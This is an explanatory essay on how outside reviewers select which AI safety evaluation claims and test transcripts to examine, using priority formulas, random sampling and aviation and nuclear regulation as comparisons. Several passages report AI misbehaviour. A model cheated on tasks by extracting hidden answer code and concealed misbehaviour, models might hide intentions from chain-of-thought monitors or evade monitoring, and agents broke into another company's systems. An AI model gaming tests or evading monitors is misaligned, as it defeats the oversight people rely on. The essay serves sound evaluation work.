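# Which AI safety evaluation claims reviewers examine, and how they report the rest

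## What developers submit, who reviews it, and why only part is examined

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system, or the practices of the company that developed it, could cause harm. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying. The developer runs many of these tests itself and uses the results to decide whether to release the system.

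Outsiders receive claims, which are statements about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that evidence could show to be true or false. Developers publish claims in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, often with little detail on how they reached the results. Some also write risk reports, which argue from many results to a judgement about overall danger. Developers also submit claims to regulators where a law or code requires it. Much of the evidence stays inside the company. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that an Anthropic risk report relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring and a survey that readers saw only in summary.

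Developers must interpret test results to make claims about a model, and they can claim more than the results support. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the card's section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A reader of the transcripts, the full records of each test run, could confirm that the model did not fail in these tests and still have no grounds for concluding that it is reliable.

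### One conclusion and the claims under it

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, has published guidance on how outsiders can check safety claims. Its sample claim is nearly the same as "this model does not give novices serious help with a biological weapon". The Forum advises reviewers of such a claim to trace the reasoning from evidence to conclusion and look for unstated assumptions, which can occur at many points.

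The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised, for example, a trial that Anthropic ran on its model Claude. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude, without its safeguards. Anthropic contracted the participants through two firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

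The most visible claims from a trial like this are how well each group scored on the test and how large the gap was. A reviewer can check them against the score sheets. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually good participants can noticeably shift the average, so a claim that the gap is small also needs an uncertainty estimate.

Claims about test design concern whether the test measures the danger at all. A written plan drafted in two days may be weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon, and question-and-answer tests raise the same doubt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes one common benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, as a measure of how well systems troubleshoot complex laboratory protocols; expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. A model that beats the experts has shown that it can troubleshoot,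 but even an accurate score doesn't establish that a novice could turn its answers into working laboratory practice.

Elicitation is how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability. Anthropic removed the safeguards, so refusals should not have hidden what the model could do, but a reviewer would also want to know whether the participants could use the model well and what tools it had. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test a model that can also carry out long tasks by itself. Someone who tests only the version meant for launch cannot tell whether the model lacks a capability or is refusing to use it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, dealt with this problem by testing two versions of one OpenAI model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*,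 the version without safeguards outperformed every earlier model on a task about screening DNA orders. It also identified a way past certain screening systems, though a malicious actor would find it inconvenient in practice.

Safeguard claims describe the product the public uses. For example, a developer may claim that it refuses dangerous requests or that its filters hold up against a persistent user. A trial conducted without safeguards provides no evidence about these claims. They may matter little if the unprotected model barely helped anyone, but if it helped a lot, the whole conclusion depends on them.

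These claims can fail separately, but some failures also undermine the claims that depend on them. If the elicitation was weak, every reported score may be correct and still not support the conclusion. So a statement that outsiders "checked the results" can cover less than it seems to.

### Who the reviewers are

A reviewer is anyone outside the developer who checks its claims. Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio do much of the specialised testing, and consulting firms have started to enter the field. Government bodies also test models, and the UK AI Security Institute gets access to some before release. The European Commission has hired a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI and including SecureBio for three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

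In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They argue that testing a model alone cannot settle every claim, because risk also comes from computing hardware, governance and the use of models inside the company. Brundage runs AVERI, an auditing organisation that, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), launched in January 2026.

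What a reviewer does for a developer varies as much as who the reviewer is. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation** stays within the developer's own framework. Reviewers may repeat key tests, examine whether the test design measures the right thing, or go through the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.
- **Robustness** work applies methods that the reviewer chose. It includes adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards as an attacker would.
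- **Supplementation** adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example to design a specialised biology test.

The Forum notes that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. A system card could therefore truthfully credit outside experts even if none of them had checked any of the developer's claims. Robustness work has a different gap, since an independent test may contradict the developer's conclusion without showing whether the developer's reported numbers were accurate.

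Reviewers confirm some claims more thoroughly than others. Full scrutiny means going beyond the developer's account to check a claim against its underlying evidence, by reading records, questioning staff or repeating tests. In its 2025 pilot review of Anthropic, METR used internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. A review of documentation alone does not meet that standard. The Forum acknowledges that documents show how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in operation.

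### Why full scrutiny of everything is rare

Time is the easiest limit to document. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before release to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and then, NPR reports, received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

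Staff numbers are harder to establish. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio tripled the headcount of its AI team in 2025, but this doesn't tell us the team's size. The clearest count is that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, and the Forum, whose members do the hiring, agrees that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Demand for these assessments is about to grow. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028.

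Reviewers cannot examine evidence that a developer withholds, however many staff they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often receive limited access to models and information, which lowers the rigour of their work and the confidence it can support. Evaluators also sometimes test a slightly different model from the one released. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) records in a table of company practices that the UK institute worked on an early snapshot.

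Some secrecy is justified, since details of a biology test could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has proposed sorting such information into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what should stay private. Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because a fact about how a company trained its model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's risk.

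Tests are also hard to repeat. The Forum lists several obstacles: the cost of computing, the need for a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Trials with people are even harder to repeat. Two groups of 8 to 10 people, working for up to two days, would use up to 40 person-days of participants' time. Drafting the plans could take half of the four days that SecureBio had with Astra, and the plans would still need to be graded.

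### What embedded evaluators would change

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which would loosen several of these limits. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

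Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and admitted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR followed in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio has tighter terms, as it is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs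 approval to publish. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was proposing embedded evaluators as a principle for legislation.

This arrangement should ease time pressure most, since an evaluator who is present during training does not have to wait for a short window before launch. It also widens access to records and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for outside evaluators as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, but the list does not include having enough people to read the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". He offers no figures and works for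 a vendor, but he is probably right that wider access makes it harder to choose what to examine.

Reviewers' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. METR uses its own funding.

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A reviewer who cannot examine everything has to decide which claims to examine, how deeply to examine them, and what to say about the rest. In SecureBio's work on Astra, cutting the scope changed which questions it tried to answer, and the four-day window limited how far it could pursue them. SecureBio also published a disclosure comparing the shortened period with the AEF-1 figure, a reporting decision it could have made differently without changing its tests.

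A report can be called "independently reviewed" whether the reviewer read all of it without checking any of the evidence, or carefully repeated a single test and ignored the other chapters. A reader can tell these cases apart only from a scope statement, the part of a review that describes what the reviewer examined, how deeply, and what they left out.

Reviewers do not always choose what they examine. A developer that commissions a review of one chapter has already made most of the selection. It also limits how deeply reviewers can examine that chapter by restricting their access, and if it has the right to approve publication, it can influence how they describe what they did not examine.

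### A constructed submission of 40 claims

Developers do not submit their claims as numbered lists, so calculations about which claims are selected for review need an invented list. Suppose a developer submits 40 claims about a new model, ten in each of four risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and unintended behaviour. Each area has the same mix of claims.

| Kind of claim | Per area | Total | Example from biology |
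| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | 4 | 16 | Novices with the model scored little better than the control group |
| Test design | 2 | 8 | The grading rubric covers the steps at which novices usually fail |
| Elicitation | 2 | 8 | Testers removed refusals and gave the model suitable tools |
| Safeguards | 2 | 8 | Filters on the released model block requests for dangerous protocols |

Eight of the 40 claims, two in each area, are load-bearing, meaning that the overall conclusion would change if any one of them failed. The reviewer has three people for 20 business days, or 60 person-days, and full scrutiny of a claim takes six person-days on average. The team can therefore examine 10 claims, leaving 30 unexamined. In four days, it could examine only two. Full scrutiny of all 40 would take 240 person-days, or 40 business days for a team of six working only on this review.

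The example assumes that every claim takes the same time to examine. This is a simplification, since checking a spreadsheet might take an afternoon and repeating a trial could take months. The number 40 is also somewhat arbitrary, because a developer could split one claim into five or merge five into one. Examining 10 of the 40 claims therefore does not mean that a quarter of the safety argument has been fully examined. The example does not specify how many of the 40 claims are false, because the reviewer does not know that at the start either.

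## Choosing claims by their importance and their chance of being wrong

The reviewer in the constructed example has 60 person-days for 40 claims and can examine about ten of them. Targeted selection means choosing those ten because they seem important or likely to be wrong. Reviewers often do this without a formal method. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it mostly tested what the model could do rather than whether it behaved as intended, because METR considered capability the more important limit on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control for current models.

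A reviewer who wants to be more systematic can list the claims, map which ones depend on others, identify those the main conclusions depend on, estimate how likely each is to be wrong, and rank them. Mapping the dependencies and estimating the chances of error are the hardest steps.

### Mapping the argument

The list should include the developer's unstated assumptions. For example, a developer that reports a small gap between novices with and without the model is assuming that the two groups started with similar skills. Nobody is likely to check an unstated assumption, so the reviewer should ask the developer to write it down and then add it to the list.

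Next, the reviewer draws an arrow from each claim to whatever it supports. Suppose a developer concludes from a biology trial and a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting that its model gives novices no serious help. The trial is good evidence only if its grading rubric covers the steps at which novices usually fail. Both tests also depend on how well the model's capabilities were elicited. Claims about the released product's filters form a separate branch.

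Some claims do not support the conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reporting on discussions between government institutes and the AI industry, says that some outside evaluators use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. But participants also noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, and gave scores on public benchmarks as an example. If the conclusion does not depend on such a score, the reviewer can skip it and lose almost nothing, however prominently the developer displays it.

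To find the essential claims, the reviewer supposes that one claim is false and asks whether the conclusion still holds. If the trial result is false and novices with the model actually did much better, that is direct evidence that the model helps them. If the rubric is poor, the trial provides little evidence, but this doesn't suggest danger, and the benchmark still provides some evidence. I will therefore treat the trial result and the elicitation claim as essential in biology, and the rubric as important but not essential.

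### How structure changes what matters

If a conclusion depends on every claim under it, small doubts about each claim add up. Suppose that each of the eight claims the submission's conclusion depends on has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all eight hold is 0.95 to the power of eight, or about 66%. A reviewer could find every claim convincing and the conclusion would still fail about one time in three.

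Safeguards often back each other up. If a filter and a separate monitoring system each miss 20% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both, so a flaw in one matters less. But if both use the same underlying classifier, they may miss the same requests, and up to 20% would get through. A reviewer with time for only one check should probably test whether the safeguards fail on the same requests, even though the developer may not have made any claim about this.

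An assumption that many claims share often deserves to be checked first, and elicitation is the clearest case. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate the abilities of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools), especially newer ones. A developer that set the same low budget for all of its tests could therefore report its scores accurately, yet every score would understate what the model can do. In the constructed submission, each risk area has its own elicitation claims, but one team may have prepared the model in the same way for all four areas. Checking the areas separately might take five person-days each, or 20 in total, while checking the shared method once might take eight.

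Claims about behaviour can share an assumption too. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and found it somewhat reassuring that this was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR was reassured partly because OpenAI did not train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If OpenAI had penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might have learned to keep its intentions out of that text, and monitors would have had less reason to trust what they read. So a reviewer who doubts that OpenAI avoided such training should also doubt many of the claims about behaviour.

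### A formula for ranking claims

With the map drawn, the reviewer can rank claims by a simple rule:

priority = chance the claim is wrong × effect on the conclusion × chance that a check would reveal the error ÷ cost of the check

"Effect" here means the chance that the conclusion would have to change if the claim were wrong, which is 100% if the conclusion requires the claim. Multiplying the first three terms gives the chance that a check uncovers an error that changes the conclusion. Dividing by the number of person-days the check takes gives that chance per day of work.

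Suppose the reviewer gives biology 15 of the 60 person-days and is considering five of its ten claims. The claims now take different amounts of time to examine. All of the numbers are invented.

| Claim | Chance wrong | Effect | Chance a check reveals it | Person-days | Priority per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation: testers removed refusals and gave the model suitable tools | 20% | 100% | 80% | 5 | 3.2% |
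| Trial result: novices with the model scored little better than the control group | 10% | 100% | 90% | 3 | 3.0% |
| Filters: the released model blocks requests for dangerous protocols | 50% | 20% | 90% | 4 | 2.25% |
| Rubric: the grading covers the steps at which novices usually fail | 40% | 50% | 60% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Benchmark: the developer reported the troubleshooting score correctly | 5% | 20% | 100% | 1 | 1.0% |

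All five checks would take 21 person-days. Going down the list, the reviewer has time for elicitation, the trial result and the filters, which take 12 days in total. Checking the rubric would take another eight, which is more than the reviewer has left, so the reviewer checks the benchmark instead, which takes one day, and stops after 13.

This leaves out the claim about the rubric, which has a 40% chance of being wrong. Checking the rubric would be more likely to change the conclusion (12%) than checking the trial result or the filters (9% each). It ranks low because the check is slow and experts may disagree about where novices fail. I think this is a general problem with the formula. Claims about test design are often hard to check, so a reviewer who follows the ranking strictly will tend to confirm scores without finding out whether they mean anything.

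Going down the list can also waste days when some checks take a long time. With 16 person-days, the reviewer could examine elicitation, the trial result and the rubric, and would expect to find 0.37 conclusion-changing errors. A reviewer following the list would still choose the same four checks as before and expect to find 0.35. Comparing sets of checks that fit the budget is better.

The bigger difficulty is that the inputs are guesses. If the reviewer puts the chance of bad elicitation at 10% instead of 20%, the best package for 15 person-days becomes the trial result, the filters and the rubric, which leaves elicitation unexamined. Few reviewers could justify choosing one estimate over the other. Writing the guesses down is still useful, because colleagues and the developer can then dispute them.

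The reviewer should also update the ranking as findings come in. If the reviewer discovers that the trial result is wrong, the conclusion then depends on the filters, so their effect rises from 20% to 100% and their priority rises to 11.25% per day, far above anything else in the table.

Costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 test runs for one leaderboard of AI agents cost about $40,000. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how testers set up the agent. These figures cover only computing. Reading the transcripts also takes staff time.

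A reviewer who has the evidence may still miss the error in it. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that evaluators struggle to inspect the volume of records that agents produce, and that their tools for doing so are not foolproof. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases.

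### A result that depends on how testers score cheating

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a choice that a reader might overlook. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

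| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A model that cheats has not shown it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that question, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

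Suppose a developer claims that "this model's time horizon is about 11 hours". A reviewer could confirm every transcript and redo the arithmetic without finding a mistake, but the claim would still depend on the scoring rule. Checking how the number would change under another reasonable rule takes little work if the developer has kept the data, so reviewers should give this check high priority for almost any measured result.

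METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Because this conclusion no longer depended on the time horizon, someone checking it would do better to examine OpenAI's benchmark scores than to recalculate the time horizon.

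### Starting with light tests

France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, has published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should first identify the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with lightweight tests for signs of a problem worth pursuing in depth, and state the limitations in their report.

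Asking about the decision first can change the "effect" term considerably. If a company is deciding whether to release a model to the public, claims about the model's filters may matter a lot. If it is deciding whether its own researchers may use an unfiltered version, those claims have almost no effect, and the reviewer should spend those days on other claims.

A quick check can improve the reviewer's guess about how likely a claim is to be wrong. In the biology example, the reviewer could spend the two leftover person-days at the start, asking a couple of biologists whether the rubric has obvious gaps. If they find some, the reviewer might raise the chance that the rubric claim is wrong from 40% to 70%. It would then be best to spend the remaining 13 days examining elicitation and the rubric, and to leave the trial result, the filters and the benchmark unexamined.

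I would be more careful about using light tests to rule problems out. A quick reading may reveal a weakness in a rubric, but AISI's finding about fixed budgets suggests that some capabilities appear only in extensive tests. A light test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the developer elicited the model's capabilities well.

### Two regulators that check selectively

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs without verifying all of the evidence. Under a rule on "level of involvement" in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, a company applying for a certificate divides its evidence into meaningful groups. EASA judges the likelihood of an unnoticed violation in each group by whether the group is novel or complex and how well the company has performed in the past. It then combines this likelihood with criticality, meaning whether such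 a violation could seriously affect safety or the environment, and assigns the group to one of four risk classes.

| Applicant's performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Class 1 if critical, 1 if not | Class 2 if critical, 1 if not | Class 3 if critical, 2 if not |
| Medium | Class 2 if critical, 1 if not | Class 3 if critical, 2 if not | Class 4 if critical, 3 if not |
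| Low or unknown | Class 3 if critical, 2 if not | Class 4 if critical, 3 if not | Class 4 if critical, 3 if not |

In class 1, EASA does not verify the applicant's evidence. In class 2 it typically reviews a small portion of the data, and in class 3 it typically reviews a large amount and attends some tests. In class 4 it also interprets test results in detail and attends many tests. In flight testing, for example, an EASA crew takes part in only a small number of the planned test points for a class 2 item, but these should include the "most sizing" ones, roughly those that do most to determine the design's limits (EASA, 2024).

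Like the formula, the rule combines likelihood with impact, but it has no explicit term for the effort a check takes or the chance that the check finds the error. It also avoids numerical weights. EASA, responding to comments on its draft guidance, *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*, explained that it wanted to keep the process as simple as possible, for example by not adding weighting factors for novelty or complexity. I find this fairly persuasive, given how easily a small change in one guess altered the selection above. A reviewer of AI claims could use "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers and lose little.

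The four criteria would not separate AI claims very well, though. Most important claims about a new model are arguably both novel and complex, and many developers do not yet have a measured record with their reviewers. EASA treats an unknown record like a poor one. All eight load-bearing claims in the constructed submission would probably fall into class 4. At an average of six person-days each, they would take 48 of the reviewer's 60 days. The reviewer would have time for all eight, but the classes would not show which to examine first.

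A good record is also weaker evidence for AI tests than for aircraft. EASA does not re-verify identical, well-proven evidence that a company reuses in a new project, provided the evidence doesn't depend on the aircraft model. AI tests rarely meet that condition. METR began its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with an established suite of tasks, but the model's cheating made the result unreliable. Reviewers should therefore be reluctant to skip a test just because it worked on the previous model.

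The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear regulator, also works selectively. It says it must be targeted and proportionate, and its policy is for inspectors to use risk to decide where to engage with the industry. The industry writes safety cases, which explain, with evidence, why a site or activity is safe enough. ONR describes its guide to safety cases as advice for inspectors exercising their regulatory judgement.

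An inspector who relies on judgement can respond to an unusual design that a table did not anticipate. EASA's classes make it easier for an outsider to see why the agency did not examine something, but the agency also uses engineering judgement and can move an item to another class if it records its reasons. AI reviewers probably need a lot of judgement while the field is changing this quickly, so they should at least record their reasons, as EASA does.

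### Who should choose

EASA lets the applicant propose how closely the agency should examine each group of evidence, but EASA makes the decision. The applicant must show that its groups cover all the requirements, so it can't keep a topic from being discussed by leaving it out. It must also report any difficulties that arise, and EASA can then revise its involvement. EASA may review any data related to compliance, whatever class it has assigned.

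Outside reviewers of AI have no such general right. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They argue that auditors should define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating methods the company has already picked, and should be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. The biology example supports letting auditors adjust the scope. If the trial result were wrong, the filters would become the most valuable thing to examine, but a reviewer whose contract covered only the trial could not examine them.

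Developers have reasons to agree the scope in advance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists several security concerns. An evaluator who can examine the safety classifiers may learn how to bypass them, and one who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge between them. Companies commonly limit people to the information they need for their role, which is harder if the role can expand at any time. Longer reviews also take up employees' time and can interfere with release schedules. The authors think companies can probably mitigate these problems through technical safeguards and practices from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate the review.

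Agreeing on a minimum scope before anyone sees results can also help the reviewer, because the developer can't then narrow the review if the results look bad. It also prevents the reviewer from quietly dropping a question that proved difficult.

I think these reasons justify agreeing on time, security rules and a minimum set of claims. They don't justify letting the developer decide which other claims the reviewer examines within those limits. EASA's division of labour seems a sensible model, in which the developer proposes a scope and gives reasons, and the reviewer decides.

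Even if the reviewer formally decides which claims to examine, the developer can still affect the selection through the access it gives. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators can only query the model and read its outputs, from grey-box and white-box access, which expose some or all of its internal workings. They treat information about the model, such as internal test results, separately. Suppose the biology reviewer could query the model but could not see how the developer had set up its tests. The chance of detecting bad elicitation might fall from 80% to 20%. The elicitation claim's priority would then drop from 3.2% to 0.8% per day, moving it from first place to last, even though it would be just as important and just as likely to be wrong.

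Reviewers with ordinary access have almost no chance of detecting an error in some claims. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have become better at evading the monitoring system, and says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. The formula would give such a claim almost no priority, which means only that checking it would be a poor use of time under present conditions. If the evaluation's conclusion depends on the claim, the reviewer should ask for more access before giving up on checking it.

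Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The terms it offers them vary, however. Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. The lowest is for narrow investigations and includes SecureBio, though Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the current review. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information, and METR is in the third.

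A narrow scope can be reasonable for a specialist, who may have little to add on other subjects. In the constructed submission, however, a reviewer limited to biology would see only two of the eight load-bearing claims. They might find a fault in the elicitation there but could not tell whether the other three areas shared it. A developer that uses several narrow reviews should let the reviewers share their findings, or ask one of them to check whatever the areas have in common.

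### Looking where one already expects trouble

Targeted selection's main weakness is that it depends on the reviewer's existing beliefs about which claims are likely to be wrong. Suppose a load-bearing claim about cyberattacks takes six person-days to check, and the check has an 80% chance of finding an error if there is one. A reviewer who puts the chance of an error at 1% gets a priority of about 0.13% per day and doesn't check the claim. If the true chance is 30%, the priority should have been 4% per day, higher than that of any claim in the biology table. The reviewer would probably never discover this misjudgment, because they would have checked only claims that already looked suspicious.

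The problem can also persist from one review to the next. A developer with a good record receives fewer checks, so reviewers find fewer errors, and the record stays good whether or not the developer's work has deteriorated. Under EASA's table, this risk extends even to critical items, because the agency does not verify those that are neither novel nor complex if the applicant has performed well. The agency partly compensates by sampling approved companies' project files, separately from any ongoing certification, to monitor their performance.

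AI reviewers have shorter records to rely on, and their expectations come partly from failures that people have already noticed. After GPT-5.6 Sol, they will presumably look hard for cheating in tests of new models. This is sensible, but it doesn't help them find kinds of error that nobody has seen yet, so a reviewer should keep part of the budget for claims chosen at random.

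## Choosing claims and test records at random

Random selection means choosing claims or records by chance, with known probabilities, so it can select claims that nobody suspects. If the reviewer who misjudged the cyberattack claim had drawn ten of the 40 claims at random, that claim would have had a one-in-four chance of full scrutiny.

Knowing each item's chance of being selected also lets a reviewer estimate how common errors are in the whole collection, including the part nobody read. The first few transcripts in a folder don't allow this, even if nobody picked them deliberately, because the folder might list the earliest runs first, from before the testers fixed their bugs.

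### The chance of catching a false claim

Call the number of claims N, the number of false ones D, and the number the reviewer examines n. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n claims from N, and a fair draw makes them all equally likely. In C(N − D, n) of them every chosen claim is true, so the reviewer finds nothing. The chance of catching at least one false claim is therefore:

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

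In the constructed submission, N is 40 and n is 10. If two claims are false, the chance of missing the first is 30/40, because 30 claims go unexamined, and the chance of then missing the second is 29/39. The chance of missing both is the product, about 56%, so the reviewer catches at least one false claim about 44% of the time.

| False claims among the 40 | Chance that 10 random claims include one | Claims needed for a 95% chance |
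| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 |
| 8 | 92% | 12 |

Random selection is good at exposing a submission with many errors but poor at finding one or two. Examining 31 claims at six person-days each would take 186 person-days, about three times the reviewer's budget. The table also slightly overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that full scrutiny always exposes a false claim. If it does so only 80% of the time, the 44% falls to 36%.

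A reviewer might choose seven claims for their importance and draw three more at random from the other 33. Each of those 33 then has a 9% chance of full scrutiny, even if nobody suspects a problem with it. The benefit grows over repeated reviews, because reviewers tend to keep overlooking the same claims. If one such claim came up in ten reviews, the chance that at least one draw would include it would be 61%. Developers who can't predict the draw may also take more care over every claim.

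### From claims to transcripts

Random selection is more practical for test records than for claims, because reading a transcript usually takes far less time than examining a claim. One claim about a test result may summarise thousands of transcripts. If the collection is large and a share p of the transcripts have the wrong score, a random sample of n transcripts will include at least one of these with probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^n.

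| Share of transcripts with a wrong score | Chance that 5 random transcripts include one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

The size of the collection makes little difference to how many transcripts a reviewer needs to check. For a 95% chance of finding a wrong score, the reviewer needs to check 258 transcripts if ten out of 1,000 have wrong scores, and 299 if 10,000 out of a million do.

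Whether a 1% error rate is worth this effort depends on the claim. On a pass-or-fail test, wrong scores in 1% of transcripts can move the average by at most one percentage point. But if a developer claims that its model never tried to switch off its monitoring, one transcript showing an attempt is enough to disprove it, and such attempts might occur in fewer than one run in a thousand. For such claims, it is probably better to search every transcript with software and then read a random sample of those the software did not flag.

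### When the sample contains no errors

If a reviewer reads 300 random transcripts and finds no wrong scores, the error rate is unlikely to be above 1%, though it may not be zero. This is the "rule of three", which puts the limit at 3/n for n random transcripts with no errors. The three comes from the formula above. If p is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3.

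The limit has 95% confidence, meaning that any higher error rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand. The limit also covers only errors that a reader would recognise. If readers notice 80% of wrong scores, the limit for 300 transcripts with no errors found rises from 1% to 1.25%.

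The rule is too rough for small samples. For five clean transcripts it gives a limit of 60%, but the exact limit is 45%. A small collection also needs the exact formula. If ten random claims from the constructed submission all turn out to be true, the reviewer can rule out ten false claims among the 40 with 95% confidence, but cannot quite rule out nine.

### Errors that cluster, and claims that deserve extra weight

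The transcript calculations treat each record as a separate chance to find an error, but errors often come in groups. In an evaluation with 100 tasks and 100 runs of each, a faulty answer key for one task could give all of its runs the wrong score. The error rate would then be 1%, and a random sample of 300 transcripts from the whole collection would include at least one wrongly scored run about 95% of the time.

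A reviewer might find it easier to pick ten tasks at random and read 30 transcripts from each, because they would have to learn only ten tasks. They would still read 300 transcripts, but they could catch the faulty key only if its task was one of the ten, which happens 10% of the time. If they instead read one transcript from every task, they would read only 100 transcripts and be certain to include the faulty task.

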